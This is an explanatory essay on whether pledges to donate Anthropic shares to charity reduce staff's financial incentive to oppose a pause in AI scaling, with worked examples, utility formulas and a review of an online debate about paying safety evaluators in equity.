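# Charitable pledges of AI company shares and whether they weaken staff's financial stake in scaling

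## How AI company shares are promised to charity

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence pay their founders and staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. These companies compete by scaling, which means building ever more capable models with more computing power, data and money, and investors price the shares on the expectation that scaling will continue. A pause is a halt or enforced delay in developing more capable models, whether by one company or by all of them. It would probably lower the share price, so employees who own shares have a financial stake when they judge whether a pause would be wise.

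Some of these employees have promised much of that money to charity. The practice has gone furthest at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and about half of its staff take part in a programme under which the company donates extra shares, called the match, for each share an employee gives.

People disagree about whether promising shares to charity weakens the financial reason to oppose a pause, and much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a stake. When the share price falls, an employee loses wealth that would have gone to themselves and their family (their personal stake), and the causes they care about may also lose money (their charitable stake). Promising shares to charity shrinks the personal stake, but the donor's giving budget, the total they can give away now or later, still rises and falls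 with the share price. How much this matters to a donor depends on their altruistic weight, which is how much they value a dollar for their chosen charity relative to a dollar for themselves.

The promise by Anthropic's co-founders was worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). TechCrunch put the company's other share-based commitments at about $156 billion (cited in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). By comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity of every kind in 2025. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving.

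### Equity, vesting and the November 2026 listing

A new employee at a technology company usually receives a grant of equity on joining and earns it in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves early keeps the vested part and forfeits the rest. While the company is private, its shares do not trade on an exchange, so an employee may own millions of dollars on paper and have no easy way to spend it. The main exception is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors at a set price.

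A stock market listing lets anyone buy the shares. Anthropic priced its offering on 18 November 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. According to Canelakes, the offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each. It valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares the company has promised as well as those it has already issued. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17 and was at $87.64 two trading days later.

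That valuation depends heavily on future growth. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). At $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about 46 times the company's annual revenue at the first-half pace. Few would pay that much for a company they expected to stop growing, so an Anthropic shareholder has more to lose from a pause than a shareholder in a mature business with the same revenue.

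Most staff could not turn their shares into cash on the first day of trading, because a lockup period bars insiders from selling or giving away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Staff who plan to donate have a tax reason to give shares instead of selling them and giving the proceeds. In the United States, people who sell shares that have risen in value generally owe tax on the gain. If they give the shares to a public charity instead, they owe no such tax and can usually deduct the shares' market value from their taxable income, within limits.

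Many donors give shares through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The charity legally owns the assets in the account, and the donor advises on which organisations should receive grants. The donor takes the tax deduction in the year of the gift and can choose recipients later, since the law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

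### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Together they hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, or about a tenth of the company, by Sataua's count. Eighty percent of that is about 1.35 billion shares. The company matches donations from staff but not from the founders.

The dollar value of the founders' pledge doubled in six weeks, although none of them promised any more shares. In late October 2026, Sataua used the price from Anthropic's latest private funding round, which works out at about $59 a share, to value the pledge at $79.4 billion. Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price. By 4 December the stock was about 45% above the offer price, according to a *Fortune* report on OpenAI's revenue growth, which would make the pledge worth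 around $160 billion.

The founders have not pledged the remaining fifth of their equity, about 338 million shares. At the offer price, these are worth $28 billion, or some $4 billion per founder on average. Even if the pledged shares no longer give the founders a financial incentive, the shares they are keeping still could.

The founders' interest in charity is older than the company. Pollard relates Kaplan's recollection that he and Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. The pledge drew wide notice in January 2026, when Amodei, the chief executive, described it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. His reasons concerned inequality. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal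 with its economic consequences. This argument would be just as good if giving had no effect on how the founders think about scaling. It therefore gives no grounds for thinking that they designed the pledge to cure a conflict of interest, although the pledge might still have that effect.

In June, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's founders as having pledged 80% of their wealth. But in its S-1, the document it filed with the US securities regulator before the listing, Anthropic wrote that each founder had pledged 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic". Wealth also includes houses, other investments and cash from shares already sold. The two amounts are nearly the same today for people whose fortunes are almost entirely Anthropic stock, but they would diverge if the founders sold shares and put the money elsewhere. The company also described the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and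 left the timing and recipients open. The founders may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

The founders would lose almost none of their control by giving their shares away. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, that holds a single special share. That share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Sataua explains that to stay in the Founder LLC, a founder must keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A founder could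 thus give away 98% of those shares, well beyond the pledge, and still help decide how to vote the special share. The pledge therefore affects what the founders would gain or lose from a decision to slow down, but not their power over that decision.

### The match for staff

Anthropic has offered to match its employees' gifts since its early years. By February 2023, its job advertisements listed a match of three shares for every share donated, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. The company later cut this to a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of the grant for people who joined from 2025 onwards. Employees who had joined and pledged under the earlier terms kept them. Canelakes, who reported on the plan documents Anthropic filed as an exhibit to its S-1, confirms that both rates remain in force.

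Suppose an employee joined in 2022 with a grant of 100,000 shares and pledges the maximum, 50,000. Anthropic adds 150,000, so charities stand to receive 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at the offer price. The employee gives up shares worth $4.15 million before tax and keeps the same number. A colleague who joined in 2025 with the same grant can pledge at most 25,000 shares. Anthropic would add another 25,000, so charities would receive 50,000 shares and the colleague would keep 75,000.

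Now let the share price drop by $10.

| Employee with 100,000 shares | Personal loss | Loss to chosen charities |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges nothing | $1,000,000 | None |
| Joined in 2022, pledges half, 3-to-1 match | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Joined in 2025, pledges a quarter, 1-to-1 match | $750,000 | $500,000 |

The pledge halves the longer-serving employee's personal stake and creates a charitable stake twice as large as the whole grant. If this employee valued a dollar for charity as much as a dollar of their own, the pledge would raise their total interest in the share price from $1 million to $2.5 million for each $10 of movement. If they placed no value on the charity's dollar, the pledge would halve that interest. Their interest would stay the same if they valued a charity's dollar at one quarter of their own, because charities stand to receive four dollars for every dollar the employee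 gave up. For the newer colleague, the break-even value is one half. The more generous match can therefore leave a moderately altruistic donor with more riding on the share price than before, even though it looks like the stronger sign that a company wants its staff to be unselfish.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time of the listing. The total they have pledged is less certain than press figures suggest. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch used that number to estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of around $95.

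Estimating how many shares staff have pledged from the 550 million reserved for matching depends on how many pledges carry the older 3-to-1 match. TechCrunch's two figures imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each share pledged. At $95 a share, staff would have pledged about 183 million shares, worth some $17 billion, if every pledge were matched 3-to-1, or 550 million shares, worth about $52 billion, if every pledge were matched 1-to-1. The actual total must lie between these, probably nearer the lower end, because people who joined early generally received larger grants as a share of the company and could pledge a larger part of them. The 550 million reserve is more certain than these estimates, and is enough to show that the match is among the largest corporate giving programmes.

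Anthropic pays the match in what it calls Class N stock, according to Pollard. These shares have the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares but carry no vote, so the match gives neither the donor nor the charity any say in the company. They generally convert into Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them at the market price.

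### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a week before it made its S-1 public, Anthropic announced that it would itself also set aside shares for charitable use. It contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the fully diluted total as of 30 June, to a new entity, the Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add more as the company's value rises.

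Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. The fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic's example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It promised more detail on governance, and at the time of the listing it had published no timetable for payouts.

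The fund has less bearing on staff incentives than the match does. No employee gave up shares to create it or chooses where its money goes, though every shareholder now owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Someone at Anthropic who cares about displaced workers may be glad to see the fund grow with the share price, and to that extent it adds to their charitable stake, but it costs them the same whether they are generous or not.

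The table sets the arrangements side by side, with values at the $83 offer price.

| Arrangement | Who gives | How much | Match | Present holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | Seven co-founders | 80% of about 1.69 billion shares ($112 billion) | None | The founders |
| Staff donations, earlier terms | Staff who joined by 2024 | Up to half of their equity grant | 3-to-1 | Mostly the staff, until they can give |
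| Staff donations, later terms | Staff who joined from 2025 | Up to a quarter of their equity grant | 1-to-1 | Mostly the staff, until they can give |
| Matching shares | Anthropic | More than 550 million shares reserved ($46 billion) | – | Anthropic, until it pays the match |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | 846.8 million shares ($70 billion) | None | A company that Anthropic wholly owns |

Faisal puts the total at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. With TechCrunch's estimate for the staff pledges, the share counts add up to about 3 billion, or 18% of the June total. Shortly after the listing, the people and the company that had made these pledges still held nearly all the promised shares (last column of the table).

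Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The couple also created the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to Pollard, their spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved the stake to avoid profiting personally. They transferred their shares before the listing, while founders and employees with pledges have so far only promised to give theirs.

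### What the match costs other shareholders

Anthropic makes the match in shares rather than cash. It creates or sets aside shares and gives them to charities, so each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. Accounting rules still require the company to record the value of those shares as an expense. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported for the technology news site The Information that this expense appeared in the financial figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the listing.

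The reserve of more than 550 million shares is roughly 3% of Anthropic's fully diluted total of about 16.9 billion. An investor with $1,000 of Anthropic stock is in effect contributing about $32 to charities that the company's employees have picked. At the offer price, the reserve was worth $46 billion, nearly three times the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. The reserve does not include pledges that staff made after 30 September.

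Each pledge costs a fixed number of shares from the day the employee makes it, but the dollar cost has grown with the share price. A 3-to-1 match was a cheap way for a small private company to attract recruits who wanted to give, but it became very expensive once the company was worth more than a trillion dollars. That may be part of why Anthropic offers later recruits less.

All shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. The founders, who own a tenth of the shares, bear about a tenth of it, and employees who never pledged anything bear some too. An employee who donates on the earlier terms therefore directs a gift of which three quarters comes from shareholders as a whole. The charitable stake in the worked example is much bigger than the donor's own sacrifice because the donor has gained influence over shares they never owned, whose value depends on the same share price.

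### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI has committed a much larger share of the company to charity than Anthropic has, but it has done less through its staff. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. According to Faisal, Anthropic has described its own Public Benefit Fund as roughly analogous to the foundation. The resemblance is loose, because the foundation is a separate charity with the power to appoint the directors of the business, while Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary with non-voting stock and, so far, a percentage stake about a fifth as large.

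OpenAI began letting current and former employees donate their shares in late 2025. More than two years earlier, Anthropic's job advertisements were already offering to match each donated share with three more. Most of the charitable money that depends on OpenAI's share price therefore belongs to the foundation, which received it without any employee having to give anything up.

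## The view that giving shares away removes the stake

Someone who has permanently given shares away can no longer spend them. If the price then falls, the charity has less money, but the donor can still pay the mortgage and retire on the same date. On this view, a pledge therefore weakens the donor's financial reason to oppose a pause. Giving may also change how others judge the donor. A researcher who cannot profit from a high share price is easier to believe on whether the company should slow down, and an executive who has publicly promised a fortune to charity would look bad putting money first.

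Few people have made this whole argument about pledges specifically. Most of its parts come from an online discussion about whether safety-minded staff should accept equity at all, so applying them to shares promised to charity is partly a reconstruction.

### Losing the private use of the money

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, and argued that people who assess a model's safety should first make sure they would not "personally stand to lose huge sums of money" if they found it unsafe.

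Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it, but planned to take the equity for the time being. One reason was the good that donations could do. Carlsmith also wanted financial security, freedom to change careers, money for self-directed projects, and the means to help family and perhaps raise children.

An irrevocable gift takes away these private uses. Carlsmith cares about charity and puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, yet still counted the private uses as reasons to keep the shares. If they can influence such a person's decision about accepting equity, they could also influence that person's view of a pause, and a gift that removed them would remove some of that bias. The LessWrong reader recommended that staff refuse or sell shares, not donate them, but a completed gift would also prevent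 the personal losses that worried the reader.

Anthropic treats the lack of a financial interest as a qualification for some roles, and its S-1 describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested trustees". According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Dario Amodei has worried that AI workers put money before mission, and the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. These precautions suggest that the company's leaders think personal wealth can distort judgement. They are weaker evidence that donating shares is enough to prevent this, since Anthropic wants trustees with no financial interest, while most pledging staff keep at least half of their shares.

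The argument applies in full only to gifts that donors have completed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds. He votes those shares under proxy agreements but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price, or 2% of the total listed for him. He still owns the rest of the shares he has promised, and the argument applies to them only to the extent that he will give them away.

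Giving everything away could also make staff more dependent on their salaries. Savings make it easier to quit or speak up, and Carlsmith pointed out that staff without equity may still fear for their salaries. An employee who donated every share and lived on their pay would have no personal stake in the share price but a strong interest in keeping the job, which a long pause might put at risk. Carlsmith planned to keep a lifestyle and financial commitments that would make it comfortable to leave Anthropic or see the equity lose value.

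### What the founders keep

The founders have promised a larger fraction of their equity than the match covers for any employee, but they also keep far more wealth. Lichtenberg counts holdings ranging from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, each worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. Giving away 80% would leave each founder with about $4 billion, before tax and any sales in the offering.

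The pledge cuts the average founder's personal stake by four fifths, so a $10 fall in the share price would cost them about $480 million instead of $2.4 billion. The remaining stake is still nearly a thousand times that of an employee who received 100,000 shares and pledged half.

Whether $4 billion still influences its owner depends on what the money is worth to them. Diminishing marginal utility is the idea that each extra dollar improves a person's life less than the one before. A first million can buy a home and some security, while a twentieth billion barely changes how its owner lives. This seems at first to help the case for pledges, because a founder whose $4 billion halved would still have $2 billion and could buy practically anything a private person might want.

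But even before the pledge, a founder whose $20 billion fell to $10 billion would not have had to give up any comforts. After pledging $16 billion, the founder still has the $4 billion that motivated them most.

A common assumption in economics makes the point exact. Suppose that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling brings the same benefit, whether the person starts out rich or poor. If a founder's whole wealth consists of N shares at price p, and the founder keeps a fraction k of them, utility is

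ln(kNp) = ln k + ln N + ln p

The pledge lowers k from 1 to 0.2, which leaves the founder with less, but the share price is in a separate term of the utility function. Halving the price therefore lowers the founder's utility by ln 2, or about 0.69, with or without the pledge.

Another possibility is that money stops mattering to its owner above some level, say $1 billion. The table compares the assumptions for a founder whose only wealth is $20 billion in shares, and who has either kept them all or given away 80%.

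| What the founder cares about | Price halves, no gift | Price halves, 80% given | Price falls 90%, no gift | Price falls 90%, 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | $10 billion lost | $2 billion lost | $18 billion lost | $3.6 billion lost |
| The logarithm of wealth | 0.69 units lost | 0.69 units lost | 2.30 units lost | 2.30 units lost |
| Only the first $1 billion | No loss | No loss | No loss | $0.6 billion lost |

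Under the last assumption, giving shares away increases the founder's personal stake in avoiding a collapse. A founder who had given away four fifths would be troubled by a 75% fall in the share price, while it would take a 95% fall to trouble one who had kept everything. The simple argument for pledges relies on the assumption in the top row, which is the least believable account of how billionaires value private spending.

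The view is more believable for a founder who wants the money for uses such as financing political campaigns or starting another company, where the sixteenth billion would be almost as useful as the first. By making the pledge, that founder gives up money that could have had real influence.

Wealth outside the company also changes the result. On the last assumption, someone who had sold $1 billion of shares and invested the proceeds in assets unrelated to AI would lose nothing, however far Anthropic's share price fell. Ignoring tax, selling a twentieth of a $20 billion holding would make that founder less dependent on the share price than giving away four fifths of it would. Lichtenberg notes that the S-1 listed all seven founders as sellers in the offering, so they may already have some protection of this kind, but it left the amounts blank.

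For ordinary staff, the shares they keep are more likely to affect how they live. Suppose an employee has 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, and $1 million in other savings. If the share price halves, having given away 50,000 shares beforehand cuts the employee's dollar loss by half. But with logarithmic utility, the loss falls by only about 13%, from 0.59 to 0.52 units, because the gift came from the part of their wealth that mattered least to them. The remaining shares still determine whether they live comfortably or very comfortably.

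### Credibility with colleagues and outsiders

An irrevocable gift might be useful even if it didn't change the donor's judgement. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas said they had seriously considered committing all of their equity to donations, or never taking possession of it. As of October 2024, Thomas was working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. Thomas did not expect the gift to improve their own decisions much. The main attraction was that Anthropic would have at least one employee who was "legibly not biased in this particular way", in case that became useful in a crisis.

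This argument can apply even if most employees keep their shares. Suppose staff disagree about whether a new model is too dangerous to develop further. Anyone who says it is safe may be protecting their wealth, and listeners will find it hard to tell who is. One respected expert with nothing to gain could help a great deal in such a dispute. Another participant thought it mattered more for Carlsmith to avoid equity than for Thomas, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a position where visibly having no conflict of interest would matter. Thomas agreed that the case was stronger for Carlsmith.

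Another participant replied that a warning can be more persuasive when the speaker loses money by giving it. Only an employee who still held shares could say that a pause would hurt everyone's equity, including their own, and that colleagues should support it anyway.

Colleagues might take a call for a pause more seriously when it comes from a shareholder, who has more to lose from a false alarm. Suppose they believe that a shareholder would call for a pause in 90% of cases where the danger is grave and in 10% of cases where it is not. The call should then multiply their odds that the danger is grave by nine. If they believe that someone without shares would also make the call in 90% of grave cases, but in 30% of the others, that person's call should multiply the odds by only three.

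The participant who made this reply thought it failed with the public. Many outsiders believe that AI companies talk about extinction to help business by making their products sound powerful, so they would expect a shareholder to raise many false alarms. If they expected a false alarm in 60% of harmless cases, the shareholder's warning would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and a speaker with no shares would be more convincing.

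Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had to answer this suspicion after resigning from Anthropic in 2026. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The lost equity may have made some readers more willing to believe his post, but it probably does not explain why the post had drawn more than 115 million views by the time of that report.

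Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his former employer. A pause by Anthropic alone might benefit OpenAI, its main competitor, so a suspicious listener could still find a financial motive for his criticism of Anthropic. His broader warning about AI is harder to explain that way, because a pause across the industry would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares too.

A shareholder's warning is more credible because they stand to lose money by speaking out. But when a shareholder calls a model safe enough to release, colleagues have reason to discount that judgment because it suits the shareholder's finances. They have less reason to discount it if the speaker has given up every share. An irrevocable gift therefore suits someone who must assess models impartially better than someone whose main aim is to persuade fellow shareholders to stop.

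A partial pledge removes less of the stake. Thomas reported making a legally binding pledge of half their equity, the most that the match covered. Thomas expected to donate most of the rest, but an outsider would have to take that on trust. Donors may also regret a binding pledge. Thomas later wondered whether pledging that half to charities had been a mistake, since political giving might have done more good.

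### Promises made in public

Donors who have not yet handed over their shares may still feel pressure to keep their promise. If the founders broke their pledge, they would probably lose standing with staff, many of whom have made pledges of their own. For years, though, few outsiders knew enough about the founders' pledge to hold them to it. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a founder recalled that everybody had considered the pledge obvious. A LessWrong reader had to ask what the 80% referred to and found almost nothing about it online.

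That changed with Amodei's January 2026 essay, which made the promise harder to break even though it defended the pledge on other grounds. Public pledges can still go unpaid, however. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, notes critics' complaint that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, have yet to follow through.

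Even if publicity makes the founders keep their word because keeping the money would be embarrassing, it doesn't make it embarrassing to oppose a pause. A founder could resist every proposal to slow down, watch the share price rise and donate the full 80% without breaking any promise. The pledge would also be an obvious defence if critics accused that founder of putting money first.

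## The view that pledged shares are still a stake

A founder who has promised four fifths of a fortune to charity can still want the fortune to be as large as possible. On this view, a pledge changes who benefits from a high share price, but the donor still wants one. So employees who care deeply about charity may have as much reason to dislike a pause in scaling as colleagues who plan to spend everything on themselves.

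The employee who joined in 2022 with 100,000 shares pledged half of them, so charities stand to receive 200,000 with the match. If the share price falls by $10, the employee loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. If the employee believes that a good health charity saves a child's life for every $5,000 it receives, they would expect the charities' loss to mean 400 fewer children saved. An unselfish person might mind that far more than losing the $500,000.

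### A moral reason to want a high price

The total that charities stand to receive changes daily with the share price. Canelakes recalculated TechCrunch's estimate of Anthropic's share-based giving, which leaves out the founders' pledge. The total was $156 billion on the first day of trading, at about $95 a share, and $144 billion two trading days later, although nobody had withdrawn a pledge. In Pollard's report, the moral philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings have influenced many donors in the technology industry, calls the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to act against extreme poverty.

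Many of these donors are used to judging money by the good it can do. Effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar helps most, has many followers at Anthropic. Nearly 30 employees registered for one of its conferences in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The article names AI safety groups as likely recipients, along with the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator whose top choices supply bed nets and malaria medicines. A donor who routinely estimates how many lives a donation could save can easily estimate how many fewer it would save if the share price fell.

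A moral reason may also be easier to act on than greed. Most people know that a personal fortune can bias them, and an employee who opposed a pause for fear of losing a second home would be unlikely to admit it in a meeting. An employee who had pledged the shares could openly argue that a year's delay would cost safety researchers or malaria programmes billions, and could feel that making this argument was the responsible thing to do. Donors have less reason to guard against a motive they are proud of, though experiments would have to show how strongly people respond to money meant for charity.

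One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic thought that anyone who cared more about money than about human survival was the wrong person for the job. Another replied that it would rarely be obvious that survival was at stake, and that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization" when so much is unclear. They were discussing ordinary equity, but the reply applies at least as well to pledged shares, because a donor who plans to fund bed nets doesn't have to choose money over lives. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity, agreed that pledged dollars whose value depended on the company's success were "still a source of bias".

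A donor who weighed everything correctly might still support a pause. At the offer price, the founders' pledge and Anthropic's other share-based commitments come to about $248 billion. If a pause halved the share price, charities would lose $124 billion, enough to save about 25 million lives at $5,000 each, or 0.3% of the people now alive. If the donor counted only these losses and the people alive today, a pause would be justified if it cut the probability of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because charities would run out of ways to save lives at $5,000 each long before they had spent $124 billion.

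To favor a pause, a donor who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would need to believe only that a pause removes about a thirtieth of that risk, while one who puts it at 0.5% would need to believe that a pause removes three fifths. Informed people defend both estimates, so a donor who doesn't want the share price to fall could easily settle on the lower one. The charitable stake is a poor argument against a pause for someone already sure that the danger is great, and is more likely to influence how great donors think the danger is.

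How much a donor would lose in a pause also depends on the cause they chose. Malaria programmes would need the money just as much during a pause as before it. Safety researchers might need it more, since they would have extra time to use. But a donor who meant to pay for campaigns to slow AI down would lose little, because a pause would achieve what the money was for. There may be few such donors. Transformer quotes a prediction from an online forum that donors who work in the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and will favour charities whose aims suit their own interests.

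Some staff have left the money they plan to give away invested in the company when they could have moved it elsewhere. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, writes in *Most donors get risk wrong* that many of them hold the wealth they plan to give away in a single company's stock. When Anthropic staff had a chance to sell shares earlier in 2026, buyers could not get as many as they wanted because staff preferred to hold on. Holding on is weak evidence of a charitable motive, since anyone who expected the price to rise would have done the same.

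In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee who had helped colleagues plan their donations said they believed many people who had sold shares in earlier rounds used the proceeds to exercise stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. For tax reasons, this was "extremely leveraged for one's donation potential", at least for someone who expected the options to gain value. If the employee was right, these donors had cash that a pause in scaling would not have devalued, and they put it back into Anthropic so that they could give more later.

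### Accepting equity in order to give

Adam Scholl was the LessWrong reader who asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity in a job that involved shaping Claude's character. Scholl had already argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that nearly everyone at an AI company whose job is to sound the alarm would risk losing huge sums by doing so, and proposed paying those people in cash.

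In reply, Carlsmith distinguished two ways equity might cause harm. It might bias an employee's reading of the evidence, for example in a safety evaluation. Or the employee might read the evidence correctly and still prefer a decision that was better for shareholders than for the world. A pledge reduces the danger that a donor will knowingly put their own wealth first, since less of that wealth depends on the decision. It reduces bias much less, because the donor still hopes to find that the more profitable course is safe.

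Despite the conflict of interest, Carlsmith thought the sum too large to turn down "casually", partly because of what donations could achieve. Carlsmith guessed that many people sympathetic to effective altruism should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, had not refused equity, but said this depended on how much those employees ended up giving, and to what.

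This defence of taking equity gives employees who expect to donate more a better reason to accept the conflict of interest, but their causes would also lose more from a pause in scaling.

Carlsmith provisionally decided to accept the equity if the job lasted long enough for it to vest, keep discussing the matter with colleagues, and sell or give up the shares later if that came to seem right. A change in Carlsmith's influence at the company, or in the wider situation with AI, might be a reason to do so. Waiting lets an employee learn more before acting, but it can also make acting more expensive, because by the time they have real influence over a decision to pause, their shares and the donations they would be giving up may be worth many times more.

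Carlsmith also considered whether AI companies should pay safety staff, or all staff, in cash worth as much as the equity. They could still give to charity, and neither they nor their charities would lose anything if the share price fell. But Anthropic's programme matches gifts of equity. An employee on the earlier terms who gives $300,000 in shares directs $1.2 million to charity, while a colleague who gives $300,000 in cash directs only $300,000 unless the company also matches cash. Another possibility was for safety staff to accept much lower pay than their colleagues. Since equity makes up a large part of total pay, this would remove the conflict by removing most of what they could give away.

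A participant in the discussion of *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely brought enormous benefits. If Anthropic paid its match in this form, charities would gain nothing from reckless scaling that ended badly, and donors would have less reason to hope for reckless scaling. However, someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met, and charities might wait decades for a decision.

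### How a match can enlarge the stake

The worked example of the match gave break-even weights of one quarter for employees on the earlier terms and one half for those on the later terms. Both come from a simple formula. Let p be the fraction of a grant that an employee pledges, m the number of matching shares for each pledged share, and a the employee's altruistic weight. For each share in the grant, the employee's interest in the share price is

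(1 − p) + a·p·(1 + m)

The first term is the part the employee keeps. The second is the part that charities stand to receive, including the match, multiplied by how much the employee values a charity's dollar. An employee who keeps every share for private use has an interest of 1. Subtracting that 1 from the formula gives the change that the pledge brings about:

p·[a·(1 + m) − 1]

This change is negative only if a is below 1/(1 + m), a threshold that does not depend on p. Pledging more shares makes the change bigger, but only the match and the altruistic weight determine whether the interest goes up or down.

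The table applies the formula to a grant of 100 shares. It assumes that each person pledges as much as they can, except the founders, who pledge the amount they have promised. The last four columns give each person's total interest in the share price, expressed as the equivalent number of shares held for private use. A value below 100 means the pledge has reduced that interest.

| Who pledges | Shares kept | Shares for charity | Break-even weight | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
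|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on earlier terms (half, 3-to-1 match) | 50 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 70 | 150 | 250 |
| Staff on later terms (a quarter, 1-to-1 match) | 75 | 50 | 0.5 | 75 | 80 | 100 | 125 |
| Founders (80%, no match) | 20 | 80 | 1 | 20 | 28 | 60 | 100 |

Pledging weakens the financial stake of people who care little about charity, as its supporters hope. An employee on the earlier terms who gives charity a weight of 0.1 acts as if they held 70 shares instead of 100. With a weight of 0.5, an employee who makes the same pledge acts as if they held 150 shares, while a founder with that weight acts as if they held only 60. Because founders get no match, each share they pledge reduces their interest in the price more than a share pledged by their staff does.

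The formula also suggests that an employee who cares only about private spending and the good their money does will pledge only if pledging increases their interest in the share price. Such an employee pledges only if they prefer the result to keeping the shares. With a 3-to-1 match, that means valuing a charity's dollar at more than a quarter of their own, which is also the condition under which pledging increases their interest in the share price. The two conditions are the same because what the employee keeps and what charities receive are both worth nothing at a share price of zero and rise in proportion to the price, so whichever arrangement the employee prefers also gives them more to lose. Tax relief does not change this, because its value rises with the share price too.

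People also pledge for reasons unrelated to the share price. They may feel a duty to give, want their colleagues' respect, or wish to show others that money does not bias them. Thomas considered committing all their equity mainly for this last reason. Someone with a low altruistic weight might pledge for any of these reasons and end up with a smaller stake. The argument applies best to donors who gave because they badly wanted the money to do good, and those are the donors outsiders would be most inclined to trust.

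One participant in the discussion of *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* objected that if all risk evaluators were "incorruptible, high integrity, total altruists", the case for paying them in equity would be pretty good. The participant did not believe that AI companies' evaluators met this standard, and also favoured cash. By the formula, a total altruist with matched shares has a larger stake in the share price than anyone else. Such a person could be trusted with equity only because they were incorruptible, and so would weigh the charity's losses honestly against the danger to everyone.

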